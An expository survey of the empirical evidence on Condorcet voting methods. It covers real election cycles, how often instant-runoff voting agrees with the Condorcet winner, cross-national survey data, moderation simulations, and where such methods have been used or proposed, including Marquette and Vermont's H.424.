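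In Minneapolis, the winner depends on how defeats are measured. By margins, Arab would win, having lost to Worlobah by only 19 votes, while Worlobah lost to Gordon by 73 and Gordon lost to Arab by 225. Todd and Volić give almost the same margins (15, 73 and 225) but list Worlobah as the winner under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. Measuring defeats by winning votes would explain their result. Gordon's victory over Worlobah has the fewest votes behind it, 3,708, because the 1,572 people who voted only for Arab expressed no preference between the other two. All three methods then override that victory, and Worlobah wins.

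Todd and Volić's list includes a similar case from West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, where three candidates formed a cycle in 2022. Moray Grant lost by 9 votes, Hazel Smith by 14 and Sam Payne by 70. Minimax by margins would elect Grant, but the list gives Payne as the minimax winner. Todd and Volić report that BallotRank chose the same winner as the other three methods in only six of 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner. But in at least Minneapolis and West Garioch, BallotRank agrees with minimax when minimax uses margins, as BallotRank does.

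On the same list, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method choose the same winner in all 14 elections where minimax produces no tie. In real elections with cycles, the choice among these three methods has so far mattered less than the choice between margins and winning votes.

The treatment of unranked candidates matters even more for Baldwin's rule, which can elect Arab, Gordon or Worlobah from the same Minneapolis ballots. McCune and Wilson score those ballots in three ways. If unranked candidates get no points, Worlobah has the lowest score and is eliminated, and Arab then beats Gordon. If they share the remaining point, Gordon is lowest and Worlobah wins. If each gets a full point, as though both were ranked second, Arab is lowest and Gordon wins.

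Baldwin's rule is not a Condorcet method if unranked candidates get no points. Calia and colleagues scored ballots this way and found that the rule elected the Condorcet winner in only 93.2 percent of the single-seat elections that had one. One failure was the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election. James Bray beat every rival head-to-head, but his closest rival, whom he beat by 51 percent to 49, appeared on about 200 more ballots than he did and won under Baldwin's rule. Sharing the leftover points equally among the unranked candidates solves the problem, because a Condorcet winner then always scores above the average, as with complete rankings. A law that adopted Baldwin's or Nanson's rule would have to require this equal sharing.

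The real cycles also show some of the instant-runoff hybrids' faults. In Oakland, Resnick would have won under these rules if 40 voters who ranked him first and Manigo second had swapped the two. Hutchinson would then have been eliminated instead of Manigo, and Resnick could beat Manigo. In Minneapolis, Arab would have won in the same way if 80 of her voters had moved Gordon above her.

McCune and McCune also divide the Minneapolis voters into two groups, precincts 1 and 5 and the rest of the ward. Arab wins in both groups under instant runoff and under the hybrids. In precincts 1 and 5 there is a cycle and Worlobah is eliminated first, while in the rest of the ward Arab is the Condorcet winner. Yet the hybrids elect Worlobah when the two groups' ballots are combined.

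### How often instant-runoff voting elects the Condorcet winner

Burlington and Alaska were the only misses among the 181 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's collection that had a Condorcet winner, a failure rate of 1.1 percent. Calia and colleagues, whose 521 single-seat elections include landslides and private organisations as well as close public contests, compared several rules. The percentages show how often each elected the Condorcet winner when there was one:

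| Rule | Agreement with the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 98.4% |
| Borda | 94.8% |
| Plurality | 91.3% |

The plurality figure assumes that everyone would have voted for their first choice, but some voters would not have done so if they had only one vote.

These misses are rare because a candidate has to be both broadly acceptable and short of first choices. With three candidates left, instant-runoff voting passes over a Condorcet winner only if that candidate is in last place, since otherwise they reach the final round and win it. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves more generally that a Condorcet winner who holds more than a third of all the votes at any point in the count is certain to win. While two or more rivals remain, they share less than two-thirds of the votes, so at least one of them has less than a third and the Condorcet winner cannot be last. Montroll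 and Begich were both below a third when they were eliminated, with 28.9 percent and 28.5 percent.

Instant-runoff voting misses the Condorcet winner more often in Scotland's multi-seat contests when researchers count them as if one seat were at stake. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 elections, of which only 132 were for a single seat. Of the 1,158 elections with a Condorcet winner, instant-runoff voting using the full ballots failed to elect that candidate in 59, or 5.1 percent. Parties that run several candidates split their first choices among them, which may leave a widely liked candidate with few. McCune and Wilson found that instant-runoff voting would also pass over the Condorcet winner in a 2021 multi-seat council election in Moab, Utah.

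The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, the largest project so far, reaches a similar view. It draws on about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, roughly half of them political, and finds that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods agree "an overwhelming amount of the time". It concludes that the choice between them would make little practical difference, and leans towards instant-runoff voting for logistical reasons. That is a fair reading of the averages, but a city or state may still care if one close contest in a hundred elects the wrong person. Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting the year after such a result.

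### What the ballots leave out

Many voters don't rank everyone. In 430 collections of ballots that Calia and colleagues examined, 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4 percent completed the ballot. Short ballots make voting rules look more alike than they are, because if everybody named only one candidate, every rule would elect the plurality winner. Sometimes voters can't rank everyone because the law limits the number of rankings. In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the ballot had too few places for a complete ranking.

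The missing rankings are unlikely to have changed the Condorcet winner in Alaska or Burlington. In Alaska, Peltola would have overtaken Begich only if 70 percent of the 21,237 people who voted only for Palin preferred Peltola to Begich, but Palin's other voters favoured Begich by more than nine to one. In Burlington, Kiss would have needed 73 percent of those who voted only for Wright to prefer him to Montroll, but Wright's other voters favoured Montroll by three to one.

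The evidence for the cycles is less secure. In Oakland, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48 votes, but that count excludes 3,740 people who voted only for Resnick. If 1,895 of them, just over half, preferred Hutchinson to Manigo, then Hutchinson was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle. McCune points out that the cycle in Minneapolis may have been created by the limit of three rankings for five candidates. A voter who used two rankings on Anderson and Gaskin could rank only one of the three leaders.

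McCune and Wilson complete short ballots by assuming that people who ranked only one candidate would have split their second choices in the same proportions as that candidate's other supporters. This method preserves both cycles in the three-candidate ballots above. In Minneapolis the margins become about 175 for Worlobah over Arab, 182 for Arab over Gordon and 217 for Gordon over Worlobah. Arab then has the mildest defeat under either measure, though only by about six votes. But people who rank one candidate may differ from those who rank several, so the completed ballots are a plausible reconstruction at best.

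Limiting the number of rankings seems to matter less for how often instant-runoff voting elects the Condorcet winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* recounted the 132 single-seat elections using only the top rankings on each ballot. Instant-runoff voting missed the Condorcet winner in four elections when two rankings were counted, in one when three were counted, and in none when more were counted, although fewer elections had ballots long enough to test the higher limits.

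The same people might also have voted differently under a Condorcet method. Alaska's voters seem to have been fairly sincere. After August, Palin's supporters had unusually good evidence that ranking Begich first was the better way to elect a Republican, yet she again finished ahead of him in November, by about 5,000 first choices. This suggests that few voters respond to the weaknesses of instant-runoff voting. It is weaker evidence about burying, because instant-runoff voting doesn't reward it.

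Recounts also cannot include candidates who never ran, which Foley and Maskin regard as perhaps the more serious limitation. A centrist who expects few first choices has little reason to enter an instant-runoff election, and one who stays out cannot show up in the ballots as a Condorcet winner who lost. If a Condorcet method drew such candidates in, the two systems could disagree much more often than they do on existing ballots. Larger fields could also produce more cycles, particularly if parties began nominating several candidates for the same office, as they do in Scotland.

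## What surveys and experiments with voters show

Most countries don't ask voters to rank parties or candidates, so nobody can tell from the ballots whether there was a Condorcet winner. Surveys can provide the missing information if they ask people what they think of every party or candidate. Barbaro and Kurella's study of 253 national elections is the broadest of this kind.

### Ratings from 59 countries

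The data come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project whose teams ask a national sample the same questions after each election. The surveys cover 59 countries from 1996 to 2021. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella compared parties in 212 parliamentary elections and candidates in 41 presidential ones, using answers from 424,413 people, or roughly 1,700 per election.

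A respondent who gives A 7 points, B 9 and C 6 prefers B to A and A to C. Equal ratings count as no preference, and unrated parties rank below rated ones. Giving each unrated party the median of other people's ratings instead made no real difference to the number of cycles. The pairwise count then works as it does for ballots. None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle, but one presidential election did, Peru's in 2011.

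A sample of this size could miss a cycle in the electorate or show one that wasn't there. Barbaro and Kurella tested for this by resampling. For each election, a computer made 10,000 new samples, each as large as the original, by picking respondents at random and allowing repeats. Some people appeared in a new sample several times and others not at all, so narrow majorities sometimes reversed. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections and 34 of the 41 presidential ones, none of the new samples contained a cycle. Apart from Peru's two elections of 2011, cycles were most frequent for Iceland in 2003, where they appeared in about 11 percent of the new samples.

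Another test allows for imprecise ratings, since someone who answers 6 today might answer 7 tomorrow. Barbaro and Kurella added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, again 10,000 times per election. This breaks almost all ties and reverses a one-point preference about 15 percent of the time, but it never reverses a preference of three points or more. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5 percent of the repetitions. Iceland's figure fell to 2 percent because its cycles had come largely from respondents who rated parties equally.

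In Peru's presidential election, about a quarter of the new samples had a cycle, but the survey had reached too few supporters of some candidates. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted respondents to correct for this, all the cycles disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of the new samples. The cycle probably resulted from who answered the survey. Resampling alone could not have revealed this, because it draws on the same people each time. In Croatia's 2007 election, weighting instead raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11.4 percent. Many of the other surveys have no such weights.

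### Why close contests rarely produce cycles

The closest contest in the data was among three parties in the Netherlands in 2017. Of 938 respondents, 342 preferred the centre-left D66 to the conservative VVD, while 327 preferred the VVD. The VVD in turn narrowly beat the green party GroenLinks, by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks, so it was the Condorcet winner. Reversing both VVD results would create a cycle, which looks easy because the margins were only 15 and 8 respondents.

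A cycle is difficult to produce because the same voters would have to cause both reversals. Only the ranking GroenLinks, VVD, D66 helps both GroenLinks against the VVD and the VVD against D66, and just 50 respondents held it. Most people who like GroenLinks also prefer D66 to the VVD. A sample with more of them may put GroenLinks ahead of the VVD, but it also strengthens D66 against the VVD, so there is still no cycle.

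Surveys often give weaker evidence about who the Condorcet winner was than about whether there was one. In Germany's 2013 sample, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats 799 to 772. The Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the new samples, and the Christian Democrats were in the rest.

The simplest explanation for the lack of cycles, that parties lie on a single line as in Black's theorem, is only partly right. Distance on a left–right scale accounts for about half of the variation in ratings, and respondents seldom rank the middle party last. But in 83 percent of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe the ratings adequately. Cycles were still extremely rare, even among losing parties, with five in roughly 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates.

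### Whether Condorcet winners reach office

The surveys also show how Condorcet winners fare under existing electoral systems:

| | Parliamentary, plurality | Parliamentary, proportional | Parliamentary, mixed | Presidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 26 | 135 | 51 | 41 |
| Condorcet winner came first | 68% | 61% | 82% | 79% |
| Condorcet winner led the government | 88% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
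| Condorcet winner was in government | 92% | 89% | 98% | – |
| Condorcet loser was in government | 0% | 13% | 6% | 2% |

Barbaro and Kurella conclude that proportional systems do worst at bringing Condorcet winners to power. But these systems usually have more parties, and a party that many voters like moderately may be the first choice of only a few. In the Netherlands in 2010, for example, D66 was the Condorcet winner with 7 percent of the vote. Coalition talks then bring most such parties into government. The 68 percent in the plurality column is based on only 26 elections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 81 percent.

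Some parties and candidates did well despite losing every comparison. The Swiss People's Party won the most votes in 2011 and was the Condorcet loser. Barbaro and Kurella also report that Vicente Fox, who won Mexico's presidency in 2000, was the Condorcet loser, and that Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who came third, was the Condorcet winner. This is hard to believe, because Fox had about 43 percent of the vote to Cárdenas's 17, so Cárdenas could have beaten him only with the support of nearly nine in ten of the runner-up's voters. A mistake in the data or an unrepresentative sample seems at least as likely as a correct result.

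Ratings also differ from votes because respondents have no reason to exaggerate. This makes the ratings a good guide to sincere preferences, but they don't show how people would fill in a ballot that counted. The number of ties matters too. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis, who found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, though every election had at least one that lost to none. Different treatment of ties might explain this. D66 won its comparison with the VVD with 342 supporters, far fewer than half of the 938 respondents.

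A national sample treats the country as one district, so it can't detect a cycle in a single constituency or town. Munkøe (2014) examined 97 Danish municipal elections from 2009 and reported four cyclical results. That is a much higher rate than in the national surveys, although municipal results and survey ratings are different kinds of evidence.

### Possible cycles in Denmark and the United States

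Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections for which earlier research had reported a likely cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016. They could not confirm or rule out either cycle with their own data, because the surveys they used began after 1994 and the American one covered only two presidential candidates in 2016.

The Danish finding comes from the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2008 study of eight elections. For the 1998 and 2001 elections, Barbaro and Kurella used different data and identified the same Condorcet winners as he did, which is some reason to trust his method. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001), Kurrild-Klitgaard had already found a cycle in a poll that asked Danes to choose between possible prime ministers two at a time. In such a poll, a respondent can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A,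 which is impossible on a ranked ballot, so some of the circularity may come from individual answers.

It is unclear whether the 2016 American presidential election had a cycle. Potthoff and Munger (2021), in *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, used a survey in which people rated the candidates on a "feeling thermometer". They concluded that there may have been no clear-cut Condorcet winner, but that the Libertarian Gary Johnson may have been one. Their firmer finding is that Donald Trump apparently lost head-to-head to each of his three rivals, Hillary Clinton, Johnson and the Green candidate Jill Stein. If so, any cycle must have been among those three.

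Johnson and Stein may have done well partly because they were little known. A voter who strongly dislikes Trump and has no real opinion of Stein may give her a middling score, which then counts as a preference for her over Trump. A serious contender would have faced attacks and closer attention, and might have received lower ratings.

The answer also depends on whose preferences are counted. *Trump Is Not a (Condorcet) Loser!* (2020) used a survey of Republican primary voters' complete rankings and found that Trump was not the Condorcet loser among the leading Republicans. Kurrild-Klitgaard found signs of a cycle in Republican polls from 2015, with Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker each beating one of the others. Contests within a party may be more prone to cycles than general elections because the candidates are less clearly spread from left to right, but one possible case is weak evidence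 for this.

### Whether Condorcet methods favour moderates

Supporters of Condorcet methods often say that these methods would reduce polarisation by electing candidates closer to the median voter. Black's theorem implies that they would elect such candidates if voters and candidates lie on a line and everyone ranks the candidates by distance. The size of the effect depends on how far other rules' winners are from the median.

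In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz (2023) explain why instant-runoff voting can eliminate a candidate at the median. Suppose voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with candidates at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The centrist is the first choice of the 40 percent of voters between −0.4 and 0.4, and wins. Now suppose half the voters between −0.5 and 0.5 move further out, each staying on the same side of the center. Only 20 percent of voters are left between −0.4 and 0.4, so the centrist is eliminated first, even though they would still beat either rival head-to-head.

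More extreme rivals help a centrist if the voters' own views stay the same. In the original, evenly spread electorate, the centrist survives against rivals at −0.8 and 0.8, but would have finished last with 30 percent against rivals at −0.6 and 0.6. Atkinson and Ganz think the harm to centrists from polarised voters is likely to outweigh this help in the United States, where ordinary voters' opinions have moved apart too.

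Instant-runoff voting still has some pull towards the centre. AIhub's *The moderating effect of instant runoff voting* (2024) describes a proof that, with voters spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, it always elects someone from the middle two-thirds if anyone from there runs. When only one such moderate remains, all the other candidates stand beyond −2/3 or 2/3, so the moderate is the first choice of at least a third of the voters. That is enough to reach the final round, which the moderate wins by being closer to the median. The winner can still be some way from the centre, for example at 0.6.

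Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, compared Condorcet and instant-runoff winners using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed each state's voters on a line according to how strongly they identified with a party. In each simulated election, four randomly chosen voters became the candidates, and all voters ranked them from nearest to farthest. The draft that Foley described on Election Law Blog used 250,000 such elections per state. In every state, the Condorcet winner was closer to the median voter on average than the instant-runoff winner, and the difference was largest in polarised states such as Arizona.

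McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated the exercise with different assumptions. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, because a strong Democrat need not be far to the left. They then let voters misjudge where candidates stood, stay at home, or leave candidates unranked. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line of length 1, for four-candidate elections in polarised electorates:

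| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet winner | Instant-runoff winner | How much further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, ranks all four and knows their positions | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Voters misjudge positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Voters with no candidate nearby stay at home | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Randomly chosen voters cast short ballots | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Voters leave distant candidates unranked | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
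| Misjudgement, abstention and unranked distant candidates together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

The original finding still holds with the new way of placing voters and with errors about candidates' positions. It nearly disappears when voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of themselves, because Condorcet winners become less moderate while instant-runoff winners hardly change. For example, a voter at −0.4 ranks neither a centrist at 0 nor a conservative at 0.3, and so doesn't help the centrist in the comparison between them.

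The result depends heavily on who casts short ballots. McCune and colleagues set the cut-off to produce about as many single-choice ballots as real elections do, but the random version has a similar number and leaves a gap of 18 percent. They accept that a voter who strongly dislikes one distant candidate might rank everyone so as to put that candidate last. Alaska's August 2022 special election gives some support to both views. Voters for the candidates at the ends, Palin and Peltola, were more likely to rank only one candidate, but most of them ranked others too. About 36 percent of Palin's first-choice voters and 31 percent of Peltola's ranked nobody else, compared with 21 percent of Begich's.

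The gap closes less reliably with three candidates. In polarised three-candidate elections in Michigan, instant-runoff winners were 16 percent further from the median than Condorcet winners under the ideal assumptions, and 19 percent further with all three complications. In less polarised four-candidate elections there, the instant-runoff winner was slightly closer to the median than the Condorcet winner once the complications were included. McCune and colleagues conclude that the differences generally largely disappear, which fits their four-candidate averages better than it fits the results for every state and number of candidates.

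Moderation may not be a reason to choose a Condorcet method even where the gap remains. With all three complications, four candidates and polarised electorates, the Condorcet winner was not the closest on average in any state. The Borda winner was closest in 21 states and the Bucklin winner in 29. Bucklin voting counts first choices, then adds second choices, then third, until someone appears on a majority of the ballots. The differences were small, with average distances of 0.163 for Bucklin, 0.166 for Borda and 0.173 for the Condorcet method. The calculations also leave out burying, and vulnerability to burying is the Borda count's main weakness.

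Simulated candidates are randomly chosen voters who don't campaign, change their positions or decide that they have no chance, so the simulated elections are quite unlike real ones. In one set of simulated Michigan elections with the complications, the Condorcet and instant-runoff winners differed about 35 percent of the time, compared with only about 1 percent of real American contests. Real contests may understate the difference if centrists stay out of them. The simulations are useful for working out what would happen if centrists ran, but not for estimating how many would.

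### How people would use a Condorcet ballot

Surveys and simulations have not shown whether voters would understand a pairwise count, accept its winner, or try to manipulate it. Foley and Maskin say research has not answered how serious strategic voting would be in practice, whether voters would embrace the method once they had learned about it, or whether they would rather rank the candidates or choose between them in pairs.

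Unlike election records, an experiment can show how the same people respond to different ballots. But unless the result matters to the participants, they have nothing to gain by burying a rival, so their votes are weak evidence about strategy. In *The Condorcet paradox*, Mittone (2003) studied the paradox in the laboratory to see how stable a group's choices are when members can trade votes, a situation closer to a committee than to a public election.

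Research on public support for ranked ballots is of limited help too. Electoral Reform Research Group's *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked Choice Voting* includes work on how support varies by race and party, but in the United States "ranked choice voting" normally means instant-runoff voting. People who are happy to rank candidates may still object to a winner with few first choices. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, based on more than half a million simulated Senate elections, warns that a winner who trails in first choices early on may face challenges to their legitimacy. That is plausible, but simulations can't show how voters would react to the result. Testing it would require showing real people the same election under different rules and explaining the pairwise results to only some of them.

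The best evidence on strategy may come from how voters respond when a candidate asks them to rank nobody else. According to McCune and colleagues, Palin urged her supporters in Alaska to do this, and at most 36 percent of them followed her advice, since that is the share who ranked only her. About 8,500 more such ballots from her supporters would have been enough to make Peltola the Condorcet winner instead of Begich. Under a Condorcet method, most of those supporters would then have helped to elect the candidate they liked least. Under instant-runoff voting, they lost nothing by leaving out their second choices, because Palin reached the final round.

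## Where Condorcet methods have been used, and why governments rarely adopt them

Marquette, a small city in northern Michigan, is the only place known to have elected public officials by a Condorcet method. The city had Nanson's rule in force from 1918 to 1933 but needed it for only three elections.

### Marquette's three elections

Several American cities tried preferential ballots in the early twentieth century. In April 1917, Marquette's voters authorised their City Commission to introduce one, and the commission adopted Nanson's rule in August 1918 (Gruber 2025, *Nanson's voting method*).

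The city reversed the scoring so that lower totals were better. A first choice counted one point, a second choice two and a third choice three, and officials removed any candidate whose total was above the average. If a voter named only one candidate, the other two got two and a half points each. This equal sharing protects a Condorcet winner when voters don't rank every candidate.

The first test came in 1920, when three people ran for supervisor. The ballot had a blank space where voters expected a box, and officials threw out at least 100 ballots they could not interpret. The race wasn't close, and everybody accepted the result. For the next seven years, no contest had more than two candidates.

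In 1928 Ralph Eldredge, Simon Anderson and William Janzen ran for city commissioner. Eldredge won, and Janzen, whom people considered the weakest of the three, finished within a few points of Anderson. Many residents believed that Eldredge's and Janzen's supporters had agreed to rank each other's candidate second and Anderson last, but nobody substantiated this. Under such a deal, Janzen's supporters would have given Eldredge votes directly against Anderson. Eldredge's supporters already ranked Eldredge above both rivals, so they could only have helped him by worsening Anderson's score until Anderson was eliminated, a tactic called burying.

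Anderson ran again in 1932, beat Eldredge and Peter Schon under the city's voting rule, and announced that he would move to repeal it. Critics also complained that voters found the system hard to understand and that officials found it costly and complicated. The city returned to plurality voting in February 1933. Gruber thinks the experiment lasted 15 years mainly because contested elections were rare.

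All three winners also had the most first choices. If voters had named the same favourites under plurality voting, Marquette would have elected the same people with much less counting. The elections therefore didn't show how residents would react to a winner with few first choices.

In a mailing-list message, Schulze quotes a passage about the city from Clarence Hoag and George Hallett's *Proportional Representation* (1926). Hoag and Hallett knew of no other place that used Nanson's rule in public elections. Wakefield, also in Michigan, had adopted the rule but never used it, because of doubts about whether it was constitutional. Those doubts had some basis, since Michigan's supreme court had struck down Kalamazoo's use of the single transferable vote in 1920.

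No later use of a Condorcet method to elect public officials is known. *Who uses Condorcet methods now?*, an undated page on the campaign site Condorcet.ca, acknowledges that no parliament, legislature or local government elects its members this way, and McIntee, in *The Condorcet method*, knows of no political election outside Marquette that has used one. Silla, a town near Valencia in Spain, has reportedly used Schulze's method for local referendums, but these choose a policy rather than an office-holder.

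### Pairwise votes in parliaments

Legislatures have used a procedure closely related to the Condorcet principle for centuries. In the form common in English-speaking countries, members first vote on whether to amend a bill and then on whether to pass the result. Each vote is between two options, and the loser drops out. As in Llull's method of 1299, an option that beats every other one wins no matter when it enters the voting, if members vote sincerely.

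Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering a bill to build a road, and somebody moves an amendment to add a railway:

| | 35 members | 33 members | 32 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Road only | Road and railway | Neither |
| Second choice | Road and railway | Neither | Road only |
| Third choice | Neither | Road only | Road and railway |

The 33 members in the middle want the railway and would rather build nothing than a road alone. The 32 on the right oppose the spending, so they dislike the larger project most. The result is a majority cycle, in which building only the road beats building both 67 to 33, building both beats building nothing 68 to 32, and building nothing beats building only the road 65 to 35.

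In the usual order, the amendment fails 67 to 33 and the unamended bill then fails 65 to 35. Nothing gets built, although 68 members would rather have the road and railway. Other orders give other results:

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road only or road and railway | Neither | Neither | Road and railway |
| Neither or road only | Road and railway | Road and railway | Road only |
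| Road and railway or neither | Road only | Road only | Neither |

In a cycle of this kind, the option that enters last wins if everyone votes sincerely. Most rules of procedure put the status quo last, so it wins.

Members can avoid that result by looking ahead. In the usual order, they can see that the road alone would lose the second vote, so the first vote in effect decides whether to build both the road and the railway or to build nothing. The 35 members who want only the road should therefore vote for the amendment, even though they dislike it. The amendment and the amended bill then each pass 68 to 32. Looking ahead also changes the winner under each of the other two orders, and a chairman who can choose the order could still get any of the three results.

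If the 32 opponents preferred the road and railway to the road alone, there would be no cycle. The road and railway would beat the road alone by 65 to 35 and "neither" by 68 to 32, so they would win whatever the order of the votes, whether or not members looked ahead.

The minutes of such a debate would not show the cycle, because the house votes only twice and never makes the third comparison. Electowiki's *Condorcet method* makes this point about sequential voting in general. The procedure always picks from the Smith set, but a majority may prefer an early loser to the final winner without anyone noticing. Ranked ballots record all three comparisons, so nobody controls the order of votes.

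How much this power matters in practice is unclear. The political scientist Bernard Grofman accepts that a single cycle can include every possible policy, but he expects most outcomes to be fairly central and stable when members disagree along two or three dimensions. Many parliaments in continental Europe also don't vote on proposals in pairs. They take them one at a time and adopt the first to win a majority, which can defeat a Condorcet winner that few members rank first.

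### Private organisations

Clubs, universities and software projects have used Condorcet methods much more than governments have:

| Organisation | Rule | Use |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne | Nanson's rule, in Baldwin's version | University elections, until 1983 |
| Debian, a free operating system | Schulze | Project leader and policy votes, since 2003 |
| Gentoo, another operating system | Schulze | Governing council, since 2005 |
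| Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia | Schulze | Board elections of 2008, 2009 and 2011 |
| Pirate parties in Sweden and Germany | Schulze | Choosing candidates (Sweden, from 2009) and online policy votes (Germany, from 2010) |
| Python, a programming language | Pairwise count on CIVS | Choice of a new system of governance, 2018 |

The Anglican diocese of Melbourne and the University of Adelaide also used Nanson's method. Condorcet.ca lists another user, the executive of a student society at the University of British Columbia.

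The method suits groups like Debian, whose developers often choose among several versions of one proposal, which would split the vote under plurality voting. In December 2019 they had seven proposals on how far to support alternatives to systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems. Schulze's method lets members add another version without much risk of hurting similar ones. Every ballot also includes a default option, such as further discussion, which works much like Dodgson's "no election", and any proposal that fails to beat it drops out.

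These groups also avoid several problems that a city would face. They vote online, so a program fills in the pairwise table at no cost. Members of a software project are unusually likely to read a technical rule and check the count themselves, and no state constitution restricts how they vote. Most of these groups don't have two established parties, so their experience is a poor guide to how campaigns would work in a public election.

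Some private organizations have also stopped using Condorcet methods. Condorcet.ca still lists Wikimedia as a user, but the Wikimedia Foundation replaced Schulze's method with votes for and against each candidate in 2013, then moved to the single transferable vote in 2021. Condorcet methods are awkward for filling several seats at once. If three seats go to the top three candidates in the final ranking, the same majority can decide all three, whereas the single transferable vote gives a large minority a share of the seats.

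### The spread of instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting has become an established alternative to plurality voting. Australia has used it for its House of Representatives since 1918, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. In the United States, FairVote's *Where is ranked choice voting used?* (2026) counted 49 jurisdictions, home to nearly 14 million voters, that used ranked-choice voting or had passed it by March 2026. They included 36 cities, three counties and two states, Maine and Alaska, that use it statewide. FairVote campaigns for the system, and its total includes six states that use ranked ballots only for military and overseas voters in run-offs.

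In November 2024, voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected measures to introduce ranked-choice voting, and Alaskans voted to keep it by only 743 votes out of about 321,000. Bailey (2026), in *Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?*, argues that Democratic victories in the 2026 elections may have reopened opportunities for ranked-choice voting and open primaries, if campaigners build coalitions and organise patiently. No American state has ever held a referendum on a Condorcet method.

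### Why governments have stayed away

The labour of hand counting is the best-documented explanation for why Condorcet methods were rarely adopted in the early period. In 1925 a conference of the University of Melbourne's governing bodies judged Nanson's rule the best majority system available but, as Baldwin records, feared that counting would take too much work unless there were few candidates. Foley and Maskin also attribute the rarity of Condorcet voting partly to the lack of computers before the late twentieth century.

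The difficulty of counting can't be the whole explanation. Marquette managed the arithmetic for its three-candidate races, and Irish and Australian officials counted transferable ballots by hand for decades, which is also slow work. Computers have since removed the difficulty, yet dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted instant-runoff voting and none has adopted a Condorcet method.

Complexity is another partly documented reason. Marquette's residents complained about it, though Hoag and Hallett reported before the disputed 1928 election that the city clerk said misunderstandings had caused no serious trouble. McIntee thinks the complexity of Condorcet methods makes them hard to promote for large elections. The basic principle is arguably easier to explain than transfers between rounds. The hard part is the completion rule, which a law must specify even though it will hardly ever apply.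 Theorists have produced so many completion rules, some very elaborate, that the whole family has a reputation for being complicated. No government is known to have rejected a Condorcet method because people could not agree on the completion rule, so that part of the explanation is conjecture.

No public election has tested the idea that the public would not accept a winner with few first choices. A related problem is legal. According to *The Legality of Ranked-Choice Voting*, nearly 40 state constitutions require the winner to have the "highest", "greatest" or "largest" number of votes. In 2017, Maine's highest court interpreted such a provision as ruling out instant-runoff voting in general elections for state office. Other courts might rule out a pairwise count on the same grounds, especially when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. An instant-runoff winner can never have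 the fewest first choices when there are three or more candidates and no ties. Despite the legal obstacle, instant-runoff voting has spread to other offices and states.

The head start of instant-runoff voting is probably the biggest obstacle to Condorcet methods today, although the evidence is circumstantial. The best example is Burlington, where voters returned to ranked ballots in the 2020s and chose instant-runoff voting again, even though the 2009 result had led them to repeal it. Reformers who propose it can point to a century of public elections, existing software and a national organisation that helps with campaigns. Its defenders argue that Condorcet methods should be tested in private organisations and then in towns before any state adopts them. This caution is sensible, but it makes the lack of public experience with Condorcet methods a reason not to try them in public elections.

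Politicians' interests are the hardest explanation to test. Anderson's repeal campaign in Marquette shows that an office-holder's grievance can help to end a voting rule, though he acted after winning under it. Independent Voter News (2026) reported in January on a Republican bill in the US House that targeted ranked-choice voting, and more than a dozen states have banned it since 2022. These efforts show that a party may oppose ranked ballots, but they were a response to instant-runoff voting. Politicians who depend on a loyal base might well dislike a Condorcet method even more, because it favours broadly acceptable rivals, but no Condorcet proposal has yet come close enough to passing to test this.

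### Vermont's bills

*H.424*, a bill in the Vermont General Assembly, was a rare attempt to write a Condorcet method into state law. Two representatives from Burlington, Robert Hooper and Carol Ode, introduced it in February 2023. The bill would have let any town, city or village adopt the system for single-seat offices by a vote at a town meeting and drop it by another vote.

The bill would have let voters rank as many candidates as they liked, with ties allowed. A candidate with a majority of first choices would have won outright. Otherwise, officials would have compared every pair of candidates and declared the Condorcet winner elected or, if there was none, the candidate with the most first choices. The bill also required officials to publish every head-to-head result at the polling places on election day.

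The Vermont General Assembly's page for the bill lists one committee hearing, on 13 April 2023, with two witnesses: Hooper and Robert Bristow-Johnson, the Burlington resident who has also campaigned for bottom-two runoff. No further action followed, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2023) lists the bill as dead. In the same session, the state Senate passed *S.32* (Vermont General Assembly, 2023), which would have introduced ranked-choice voting with eliminations for presidential primaries.

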